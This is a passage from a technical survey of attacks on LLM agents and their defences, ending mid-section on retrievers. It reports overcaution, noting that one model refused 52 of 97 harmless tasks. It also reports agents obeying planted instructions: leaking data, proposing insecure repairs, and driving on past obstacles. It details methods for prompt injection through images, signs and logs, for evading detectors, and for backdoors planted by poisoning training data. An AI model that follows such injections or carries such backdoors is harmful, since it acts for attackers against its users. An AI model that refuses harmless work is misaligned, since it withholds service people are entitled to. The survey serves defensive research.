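*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, its design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What remains open |
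|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The agent can do nothing outside the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any outside data | The data can still change what goes into a call, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only, say, yes or no | A document can get itself misjudged |
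| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads the untrusted text | The second model can return false values |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which then runs on the data | The data can still change the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes up the results | The prompt has already influenced the choice of action |

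CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google and ETH Zurich, combines the dual-LLM and code patterns. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, such as an address in an e-mail, a quarantined model without tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the result in a variable, tagged with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or denies the call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains these parts and adds checks on the program before it runs.

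This design is the closest thing agents have to a parameterised query. The program is fixed before the data fills its slots, but the interpreter keeps the two separate, rather than either model.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the design's guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. If the plan has branches, untrusted data can determine which one runs, but it can't add a new one. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the extracted values are true. Protection against harmful values depends on the policies, which somebody has to write correctly.

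It also assumes that the user, the system prompt and any tool output the design treats as trusted are trustworthy, and that the interpreter tracks every dependency. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a gap in that tracking. If a secret determines whether a line of code runs, and the line doesn't run, CaMeL leaves the variable that the line would have changed marked as public, although its value now reveals the secret. They built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that restricted information cannot influence what it must not reach, whatever program the agent writes, except through whether the program finishes.

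Another assumption is that the agent works alone. Suppose the parcel firm's assistant summarises an e-mail and includes the summary in a request to a second agent that handles payments. The second agent treats the request as its user's instruction, so a planted sentence in the summary can shape its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this failure, again a problem of labels and provenance, with three agents that each ran CaMeL correctly. Their solution sends instructions and data between agents in separate fields and keeps the tags attached. Their proof covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one parent, so it does not cover a partner firm's independent agent.

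### What the guarantee costs, and the case for training

An agent that commits to a plan in advance cannot respond to surprises. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), such designs cannot express tasks in which untrusted data must determine the control flow. "Do what this e-mail asks" is one example. In Peters-Gill's tests on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL without any policies lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policy checks halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed on a banking benchmark. Shahriar and colleagues found that stronger protection consistently used more time and tokens across the defences they surveyed.

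These drawbacks make it attractive to rely on training instead. If training can reliably teach a model to keep instructions and data apart, a firm could have the protection without the rigid plans. The best recent evidence that it can is from Peters-Gill's own comparison runs, in which agents relied on the models' training without CaMeL. Attacks succeeded in none of 949 tasks against GPT-5.5 and in 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, compared with 36% against the older GPT-4.1. A firm using GPT-5.5 might reasonably question how much protection CaMeL would add.

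Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against reading the zero as general robustness, because the benchmark may not contain the strongest attacks. They also cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model. Fable 5's figure is also hard to interpret, since the model refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks. *The Framing Gap* (2026) directly compares a trained defence with a split between planner and reader, and finds that reworded attacks got past the first but not the second. The comparison used one small model, so it provides little evidence about frontier models.

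Because an attacker can make many attempts, a low failure rate is a weak basis for letting a model authorise payments on its own, though it may be good enough for an assistant that drafts replies.

### The refund case under CaMeL

Take again the e-mail that asks for an "approved" refund to the attacker's account. No employee has asked for anything, so the trusted instruction has to come from the firm's standing task for the mailbox. The privileged model turns that task into a program before it processes any e-mail:

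1. Read the e-mail and tag its text as untrusted.
2. Have the quarantined model extract a parcel number and choose a reason from a fixed list: lost, late, damaged or other.
3. Look up the parcel in the firm's records, including its delivery status, the price and the account that paid.
4. If the records show that the parcel is lost, refund that price to that account.
5. Otherwise, open a ticket for a clerk.

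The planted sentence reaches only the quarantined model. Even if it completely subverts that model, the model can return only a parcel number and one of four reasons, and no step takes an account number from the e-mail. A policy can add a second safeguard. One example from Nikolaou and colleagues permits a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount derives from untrusted data.

Applied strictly, however, this policy would also block legitimate refunds. The program found the price and the account by looking up a parcel number from an e-mail, so both depend on untrusted data. The firm needs an explicit exception, for instance one that applies once ordinary code has confirmed that the parcel belongs to the customer who sent the e-mail. Garby and colleagues give such exceptions their own command so that a reviewer can find each one. If the check relies only on the sender's address,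 a forged address will pass it, but the money will still go to the account that paid for the parcel.

Damage claims are harder to handle because the evidence is a description and a photo from the person requesting the refund. If the quarantined model's verdict triggered the refund, a persuasive sentence in the description could make the program take the branch that pays, without violating control-flow integrity. The program above therefore sends these claims to a clerk, along with any request it wasn't written to handle, such as splitting a refund between two cards.

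Messages from the chat window need the same treatment as those from the mailbox. CaMeL's design assumes that the user is trustworthy, but here the user is a customer who may be the attacker. If the privileged model wrote its program from the customer's message, the customer would choose the actions. For a similar shop assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest allowing only a fixed list of requests and requiring a login before any change to an order.

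None of this helps if the attacker has altered the downloaded model or the template that wraps its messages. The design trusts both, so the interpreter would run the attacker's plan as if it were the firm's.

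## Laboratory experiments on direct inputs: APIs, user interfaces, sensors and monitoring feeds

The parcel firm's chat window runs in the customer's browser, on a machine the firm does not control. When the customer presses "send", a script on the page sends the message in a request to the firm's API. Orchestration code on the firm's server then adds the message to the context.

Suppose the page rejects messages longer than 500 characters and offers a menu of four reasons for a refund. A customer with a little technical knowledge can copy the request that the browser sent, change it to include a 20,000-character message and a fifth reason, and send it to the API from another program. Nothing in the request shows that the page's checks never ran. Web developers therefore repeat every check on the server and treat the page's checks as a convenience for honest customers who mistype. A filter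 that looks for planted instructions also has to run on the server.

The server should also store the conversation and assign message types itself. If the page sends the whole conversation each time, with a type attached to every message, a customer can relabel their own words as a system message. A model trained to rank its sources would then follow those words more readily.

All this follows from how web software works, so it needs no experimental proof. Users also try, with varying success, to get models to answer requests they would normally refuse, through both chat windows and APIs. Even an honest user may send text written by an attacker, because a link can fill in the chat box in advance.

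### Form fields and free content

An attacker can put an instruction in a form field that accepts free text, such as a name or street address. Dates, star ratings and choices from a fixed list can't hold a sentence if the server enforces the format. If a firm puts the customer's name in the system prompt so that the assistant can greet people by name, an attacker can enter a thirty-word instruction as the name, and it will appear in the most trusted part of the context. The firm could limit the field's length, or have ordinary code add the name to the greeting after the model has finished.

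Documents, images, audio and code have no such format to enforce. Software extracts all the text in a PDF, including white letters on a white page. The model receives code with its comments. An encoder converts small patches of a photo into lists of numbers, which join the words in the input sequence. Speech goes through either a transcription program or its own encoder. A text filter can't inspect a photo or sound that an encoder handles directly. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which instructions embedded in images and audio got past text-only defences.

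### Changing pixels within a limit

An attacker who wants to hide an attack from people can spread it over a picture as small changes in colour. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes the task as finding an altered image that makes the attacker's chosen output as likely as possible, under a limit that keeps the picture looking much as it did. With a limit on every pixel, the attacker looks for a change d that solves

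maximise log p(y | x + d, q), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every i

Here x is the original image, q is the user's question, y is the output the attacker wants, and dᵢ is the change to one colour value of one pixel.

Image files usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the software divides these by 255. A limit of e = 16/255 therefore allows each number to move by at most 16 steps, or about 6% of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136, and one of 250 anywhere from 234 to 255, because 255 is the maximum.

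Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. For small changes, the attacker's score rises by roughly Σ gᵢdᵢ, where gᵢ is the model's sensitivity to value i and dᵢ is the change to that value. The attacker gains most by changing every value by the full e, here 16/255, in whichever direction raises the score. If all the sensitivities have the same size g, the score rises by 16/255 × 150,528 × g, or about 9,400g. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by only e × √150,528 × g, or about 24g. A model can therefore work well on noisy photos and still fail on a picture that an attacker has changed by no more than the noise would.

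Real models are not linear, so attackers take many small steps and recompute the sensitivities after each one. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model like the parcel firm's. For a closed model, the attacker has to attack a similar open model and hope the result carries over, or learn from the replies to many queries. The same method works on sound, with e limiting the change to each sample of the recording.

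The limit is only a rough guide to what people notice, since a change of 16 steps may be visible in a clear sky but not in gravel. The attack also works better on uploaded files than through cameras, because small perturbations often fail under real-world noise, as Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) note in *CHAI*. They instead tried to make a drone's model choose the wrong roof for an emergency landing by using a patch, which changes pixels without such a limit but only within one region. Although they had full access to the model, a patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded in only 10% of cases. One covering 64% succeeded in 40% but would be impossible to hide.

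Small or faint text is a simpler alternative, but it can also fail. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), even bright purple text became unreliable below a certain font size. In separate tests, the model often missed text whose colour blended too closely into the picture.

### Text that appears when software shrinks an image

Many systems shrink an image before the model processes it, to save computation. Reducing a picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 turns each block of 64 pixels into one. The crudest method keeps one pixel from each block. An attacker who knows which pixel it keeps can write a message into those pixels alone, changing less than 2% of the original pixels but filling the small version with the message.

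Smoother downscaling methods average neighbouring pixels. An attacker can exploit this by forming large letters from slight differences in brightness beneath a busy texture, such as leaves or woven cloth. The texture hides the letters at full size, but averaging removes it and leaves the letters readable.

*Chameleon* (2025) reports that an attack that keeps adjusting the image according to the model's replies succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for attacks that do not adapt. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test without that feedback. The researchers fixed 300 images in advance and asked four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, to describe each image and any text in it. An attack counted as a success only if the model did not report the hidden instruction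 in the 512-by-512-pixel image but did report it after the image was shrunk.

An average of 58.75% of attempts met this definition at 64 by 64 pixels. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128, 6.85% at 224 by 224 and 5.60% at 336 by 336, so the attack depends on severe shrinking. An existing image generator that hides patterns in scenes reached 41.08% at the smallest size, which suggests that the basic attack needs little new technique. Zhao and colleagues measured the models' output and do not claim that a person would have overlooked the letters.

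Even when agents noticed a hidden instruction, they usually did not act on it. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages, an agent using Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.00%. An agent using GPT-4o noticed it in 30.33% and acted in 3.67%. The comparison images led to such actions in 2.33% and 1.67% of cases, respectively, so the hidden text added about two percentage points.

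For the parcel firm, the risk is greatest when someone trusts a picture because they have looked at it. A clerk might check the full-size photo of a damaged box and approve it for processing, while the model receives a smaller version showing a sentence the clerk did not see. Showing the clerk the smaller version would remove this discrepancy.

In Zhao and colleagues' defence tests, smoothing the images, recompressing them or masking random parts of them barely helped. The attack success rate stayed between 67% and 69%, against 68% without a defence. Their detector, ScaleGuard, compares the full-size image with nine shrunken versions and rejects it if text consistently appears only in the small ones. It reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after the attacker had one round to adapt to it. It rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the main test, though a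 detector with a false-alarm rate of about 4% could also produce that result by chance. ScaleGuard needs ten versions of every image, and the delay this causes is unknown.

### Printed signs in front of a camera

An attacker can reach a robot's model by putting up a printed sign where the robot's camera will see it. Burbano and colleagues studied vehicles and drones that rely on a vision-language model, which processes images together with text. Their method searches for a sign that works from many viewpoints. A second language model proposes short phrases and uses the target's replies to identify the ones that fail. A search program then tries combinations of phrase, letter colour and background colour, and concentrates on the most successful ones. The attacker has to know the system's instructions and query the same model beforehand, but needs no access to the vehicle.

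The table shows the share of cases in which the model made the error the attacker chose, first without a sign and then with one. Burbano and colleagues inserted the signs digitally into images that the search program had not used.

| Task | Attacker's aim | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone emergency landing | Land on a crowded roof | 0% → 71% | 22% → 52% |
| Drone search for a police car | Identify the wrong car | 0% → 91% | 15% → 67% |
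| Driving | Take an unsafe action, such as moving off | 2% → 82% | 33% → 51% |

InternVL made the driving error in a third of cases even without the sign, so the sign accounts for only part of the 51%. The paper's headline figure for the police-car task is 95.5%, but the highest rate in its detailed results is 92.5%.

The wording mattered more than the colours. On the landing images used in the search, signs with optimised colours but a poorly chosen phrase fooled GPT-4o in 6% of cases, compared with 25.5% for a good phrase in plain colours and 73% for a good phrase in optimised colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in individual driving examples, which could help an attacker avoid notice where few people read the language.

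Burbano and colleagues then printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robotic car whose way was blocked by a second car. GPT-4o told the car to drive on in 88% of cases when the sign was on the blocking car and 92.5% when it was beside the route, compared with 4% without a sign. One of its explanations mentioned the danger of a collision, then cited the sign as the reason to proceed. InternVL again followed the signs less often, giving the command in 54% and 42% of cases respectively, compared with 17% without a sign. In a flight simulation with a moving drone and a shaking camera, a sign on the hazardous roof diverted 92% of landings. The success rate stayed above 60% in both drone tasks when rain was added digitally. The study discusses filters, safety training and provable defences but does not test them.

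*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the system's name but not what its user has asked. The researchers chose phrases that a separate model could read easily, addressed them to the system by name and placed them where an image model's attention was strongest. They tested six models on a ground vehicle, and the table gives the range of attack success rates.

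| Condition | Easy | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 m: 81–99% | 3 m: 50–89% | 5 m: 5–36% |
| Viewing angle | Head-on: 67–99% | 45°: 53–82% | 60°: 3–31% |
| Light | Day: 61–100% | Dusk: 62–98% | Night: 55–97% |
| Blur | Clear: 67–99% | Moderate: 64–82% | Strong: 25–55% |

Darkness had little effect on the attack, but distance and viewing angle had a large effect. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewing angle, but that is true only up to about 45°, not at 60°. Distance protects a moving vehicle less than the table suggests, because a sign that is illegible at five metres becomes legible as the vehicle approaches. A larger sign would also extend the range. The study counts an attack as successful whenever the target word appears in the output. This is reasonable for a vehicle that can only answer with a driving command, but in the question-answering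 tests it could also count a model that quotes the sign to reject it as a successful attack.

The robot-arm study by Samarakoon and colleagues helps explain why models differ. They photographed a table with plastic fruit, three coloured baskets and a printed note, and asked three models to plan where the arm should put a piece of fruit. No arm moved in these tests. The experiment included 5,670 trials, counting controls, and used 20 different malicious notes. These notes misdirected Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% of attack trials, GPT-4o in 27.0% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. A note with a friendly greeting did not misdirect any of them.

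Qwen mentioned the note somewhat less often than GPT-4o (in 24.2% of trials, against 35.1%) and was far less likely to obey it after mentioning it (20.7%, against 76.7%). This gives overall rates of 5% for Qwen and about 27% for GPT-4o. Notes that looked like ordinary basket labels never worked, but those made to look like messages from an operator or a safety system succeeded in 57–80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Giving the arm a more detailed command did not help. When the operator spelled out the sorting rule, notes that rewrote the rule began to work, in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini.

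Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene lowered GPT-4o's attack success rate to 6.7%, and having the same model check the plan in a separate call lowered it to 4.1%. Both defences worked at least as well for the other two models. Software that found and covered all text in the picture stopped every attack. Ling and colleagues also got their best protection from covering all text. Covering only suspicious words, or telling the model to disregard only irrelevant or harmful text, preserved more of the useful signs but let more attacks through.

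The parcel firm's sorting robot couldn't use the strongest defence, which is to ignore text, because it has to read the labels. Ignoring text can also be dangerous. In a demonstration from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user asked a robot arm to box a toy with a handwritten wet-paint warning, and an unprotected GPT-4o ignored the warning. In another, words in a nearby artwork made it refuse a legitimate request. The proposed defence, which judges whether text is relevant to the task, handled both cases correctly, but two demonstrations are too few to establish an error rate.

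Most of the models in these sign experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and none was a frontier model of late 2026. Current models may follow signs less often. Distance and blur limited the attacks partly because of the camera and the older models' vision, so better vision could make small or distant signs more effective.

### Instructions in monitoring data

Some firms now let agents read their monitoring data, or telemetry, which consists of event logs, performance measurements and traces of how requests move through the system. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, attacked agents that use telemetry to investigate faults in computer systems and propose or carry out repairs.

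An outsider cannot normally edit a firm's logs but can cause the firm's software to write to them. If someone looks up a nonexistent parcel number on the parcel firm's website, the software records an error and often includes the number as typed, so a visitor who types a sentence instead can put that sentence in the log. Enough errors in a short time set off an alert, which starts the agent, and the agent collects the logs to find out what went wrong.

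Pasquini and colleagues automated these steps with a program that explores a site's public pages and sends faulty requests to every input it finds. The planted text contains a false diagnosis and a matching repair, such as returning to an older software version with a known security hole. They tested three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, running each of the 36 combinations five times for a total of 180 trials.

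The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average, with 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the newer GPT-4.1. A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's repair, whether or not anyone then broke into the system. Another language model judged the outcomes, and a manual check of 20 runs found no errors in its judgements. Among the applications, the success rate was lowest, at 82%, for a hotel booking site that recorded only the web addresses of requests, because the encoding of spaces and punctuation in those addresses garbled the text.

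Conventional injections, which tell the model to disregard its instructions, failed every time in the same setting, and the agent recognised more than half of them as malicious. A false diagnosis looks like evidence for the task because it contains no instruction to abandon it. Detectors did badly for the same reason. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every planted diagnosis, and the research system DataSentinel caught 15%.

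A human reviewer might not do much better at spotting the false diagnosis, because the agents sometimes added true details to it, such as the exact version of the firm's web server, which the attacker had not supplied. An engineer who checks those details will find them correct.

The defence that worked removes the attacker's text before the agent reads it, and no attack succeeded with it in place. During set-up, Pasquini and colleagues send a harmless marker through every input they can find and note which telemetry fields it reaches. While the system runs, software replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12", always using the same label for the same text. The agent can still tell, for example, that one user caused forty errors, but it cannot read what that user wrote.

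Covering text harms performance far less here than on a street or in a sorting hall, because an agent can usually diagnose a fault without reading what visitors typed. On 12 simulated faults with three runs each, the agent solved 17 of 36 cases with the defence and 18 without it. With the defence, the agent might do worse on a fault that depends on the input itself, such as a crash caused by an unusual character in a customer's name. The defence also misses any field that the set-up did not discover. Developers can add fields whenever they change the software, so the firm would need to repeat the set-up after each update.

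## Laboratory experiments on poisoned training data and models

An attacker can also target the parcel firm's assistant before the firm builds it, by getting content into its model's training data. Poisoning means corrupting that data, or the model itself, so that the model later behaves differently. The usual aim is to create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a trigger appears in its input, when it behaves as the attacker chose. The trigger may be a rare string of characters, a common phrase or a kind of file name. The backdoor is in the model's parameters, unlike Gurple's "back door", which is stored data.

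Quality tests rarely contain the trigger, so a poisoned model can pass them all.

### Routes into the training data

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, mostly scraped web pages, and then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples. Anyone who can publish on the web might get text into the pretraining data. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the current pages. If a listed site's domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve new content to everyone who downloads the dataset later. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) cite Carlini and colleagues, who demonstrated this attack, and examine a broader route, the comment sections under ordinary web pages.

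Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in saved pages with their own text and ran the pages through openly available processing tools. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these three percentages gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one modern training collection. To get 250 poisoned documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comments. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, where spam protection would raise both figures. Advertisements did not work as a route because their text does not appear in the page text that crawlers save.

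Fewer people can write to fine-tuning data, but each example affects the model more. The data comes from contractors who write example answers, crowdworkers who mark which of two answers is better, and agent developers who record other agents at work. A customer who tries to poison the parcel firm's highly rated conversations writes only their own side of each one, so they would first have to get the assistant to give the bad answer. An attacker can also publish a model that already contains a backdoor, which is a different attack from hiding malicious code in a model file.

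### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested how much poisoned data an attack on pretraining requires. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the text. Including repeats and runs that varied the amount of clean data, they trained 72 models.

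Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and ended in several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger, a harmless behaviour that researchers can measure during pretraining, before the model can follow instructions. The experimenters used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while text without the trigger stayed coherent.

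The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text made no difference. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues taught an existing model to switch from English to German. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to do the same, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%, whether the full set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

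The pretraining experiments did not cover models above 13 billion parameters or complex behaviours such as harmful actions by an agent. They also did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Fixed count or fixed percentage

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. The table compares that assumption with a fixed number of poisoned documents, using the experiment's average of 1,680 tokens each. The last row extrapolates to a much larger dataset.

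| Training data | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.0000028% | about 8.9 million |

If attackers must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, they need more documents as the dataset grows, so the largest models are the hardest to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger dataset adds no work, and a larger crawl offers more places to plant them. A plausible reason a fixed number could be enough is that clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger.

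Graf and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could make a model prefer one brand over another, a case where clean text could compete with the poison. They report their results by the poison's share of the training data, but these results also seem to depend more on the number of poisoned tokens. A 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% were each trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens. The poison shifted their preferences by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points respectively, despite the tenfold difference in share. Model size differed too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

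In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of the answer pairs in human preference data so that a trigger would make models trained on the data mention a particular company or political topic. Across 22 models, the average increase in such mentions ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

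When Fu and colleagues varied the share from 0.01% to 5%, they fitted the equation

log f = ar + b

where f is how often the model mentions the target, r is the poisoned share, and a and b are constants for each model and target. The fit can't hold over the whole range, since for Qwen-1.5-14B and one of the companies it puts f above 100% at a share of 5%. It also doesn't contradict the 250-document result. The dataset stayed the same size throughout, so the share and the count rose together and the experiment could not show which of them mattered. Preference data may also be a clumsy way to plant behaviour. With 10% of pairs poisoned, the models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) learned to prefer the attacker's answers but carried that preference only partly into what they wrote.

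The share does matter if the attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly follows

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. They prove that under smooth conditions a would generally be 2, so that halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Damage of this kind has no trigger to keep it apart from ordinary text, and every clean document pulls the model the other way.

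### When the backdoor is an action

Poisoned data can easily teach a model to output gibberish. In a follow-up a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's program. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data.

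The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command for 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string planted in other text. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so both figures overstate the risk of a single run. The file path is the more worrying trigger because it can occur naturally on the victim's computer, in which case the attacker doesn't need to plant it. With the same amount of data, the file path's success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

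In this experiment, 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, so 250 is not a universal threshold. Hu and colleagues did not repeat the 2,500-document test with the file path, and they used only one dataset size, so nobody yet knows whether a fixed number of documents is enough for actions regardless of dataset size, as it is for gibberish.

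### From a teacher agent to its student

Developers often fine-tune a cheaper student model on records of a strong agent, the teacher, working through many tasks. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses can therefore influence the student without editing the dataset directly. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in web pages and tools that told the teacher to send private data to an outside server. When the teacher obeyed, the record of it leaking the data became a training example for the student.

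In the customer-service test, 200 of 4,000 records carried the malicious action. In the web-browsing test, 1,242 of 54,000 did, even though other models had first screened the records for quality. After fine-tuning, the customer-service student leaked data in 100% of tasks and the web-browsing student in 92% when they encountered the same planted text. Without fine-tuning, that text had succeeded in 17% and 41% of cases respectively, so training on the records made the prompt injection much more reliable. Part of the rise may be because fine-tuning made the students better at using tools. The web-browsing student completed under 1% of its tasks before training and 16% afterwards, an improvement that would reassure a developer who checked only task performance.

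When Boisvert and colleagues instead added poisoned records directly, they found a sharp threshold in the customer-service test. The attack had no effect with 40 records and worked in 1% of tasks with 80, but it worked in 97% with 100.

### What later training removes

Fine-tuning a downloaded model on the parcel firm's own clean examples may weaken a hidden backdoor, but the size of the effect varies widely between experiments. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated the German-switching backdoor in one model by training it to answer German questions in English. That is a favourable case, because a defender can write examples that contradict a backdoor only if they know what it does. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, ordinary instruction training reduced the brand bias from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

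In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with coding models whose backdoors worked every time. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% for models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. In a similar test by Boisvert and colleagues, the backdoors still worked in more than 90% of customer-service tasks and in all web tasks. The clean customer-service data consisted mostly of unrelated examples, which might explain why the fine-tuning failed there, but the clean web data was an unpoisoned version of the original training data. Boisvert and colleagues had also poisoned a quarter or half of the examples in the original training sets, so the backdoors may have been unusually strong.

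Reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks, did almost nothing to remove the backdoors in either study. Their success rates afterwards were 7%, 20% and 8% in Zhan's study, and the rate stayed at 99.6% in a separate test by Boisvert. An agent that finishes its task and also leaks data still earns the full reward, and the trigger may never come up during training. Attackers can also make a backdoor harder to remove in advance. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor still worked 76% of the time after both stages.

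### Hashes, provenance records and filters

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If a list of web addresses includes the hash of each original page, a user can detect that the new owner of an expired domain has replaced the content. The check also rejects pages that their owners have legitimately updated. It can't detect poison that was already on the page when the hash was computed, such as a comment posted before the crawl. For the parcel firm, a matching hash confirms that the downloaded model is the one its publisher released, and a digital signature helps confirm who the publisher is. Neither rules out a backdoor that the publisher trained into the model or inherited. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, likewise concludes that hashes, signatures and records of a model's lineage do not on their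 own establish that the model behaves safely.

Provenance records can still help a developer decide which text to trust. Current filters mostly judge a page as a whole, so a poisoned comment can pass the filter if the article above it is good. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time. These measures would lose some useful discussion, and they would not catch poisoned text in the article itself.

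Filters that look for malicious content did poorly on the agent records. Boisvert and colleagues tried four safety models on the records they had poisoned directly, and none found more than 8% of the malicious ones. On the web records from the injected teacher, the best model caught 69% of the poisoned records and flagged no harmless ones, but it missed more than 370, and the attack had begun to work with 225. On the customer-service records, the model that caught the most found 21% but also flagged half of the harmless records. A detector that examines the finished model's internal activity caught every triggered task but also flagged at least 97% of the harmless ones.

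Filtering is harder because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is fixed. If an attacker gets 2,500 documents into a crawl and a filter removes 90% of them, the remaining 250 are still enough for the gibberish backdoor. Filters work best on poison that looks odd. Some developers have a model paraphrase web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Hu's most effective documents were also ordinary prose, without strange strings or chat transcripts. Searching for a known trigger has limits too. Fu and colleagues poisoned data labelled with the years 2024 and 2025, and the models also behaved badly when the label was 2026 or 2027.

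Because nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, restricting its permissions, and requiring human approval for risky commands. These checks work even when the defender doesn't know the trigger.

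## Laboratory experiments on stored data: document collections and agent memory

A planted policy document or a false note in an assistant's memory can change the answer to the next customer's question, whereas a poisoned training example has no effect until someone trains a model on it. Gurple places both document collections and agent memory behind the back door, and text from both usually reaches the model through the same kind of search.

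### How a retriever picks its texts

The parcel firm's retriever compares lists of numbers called vectors. It finds the k chunks whose vectors are most similar to the question's and adds them to the context. Most of the experiments below use k between 3 and 5.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

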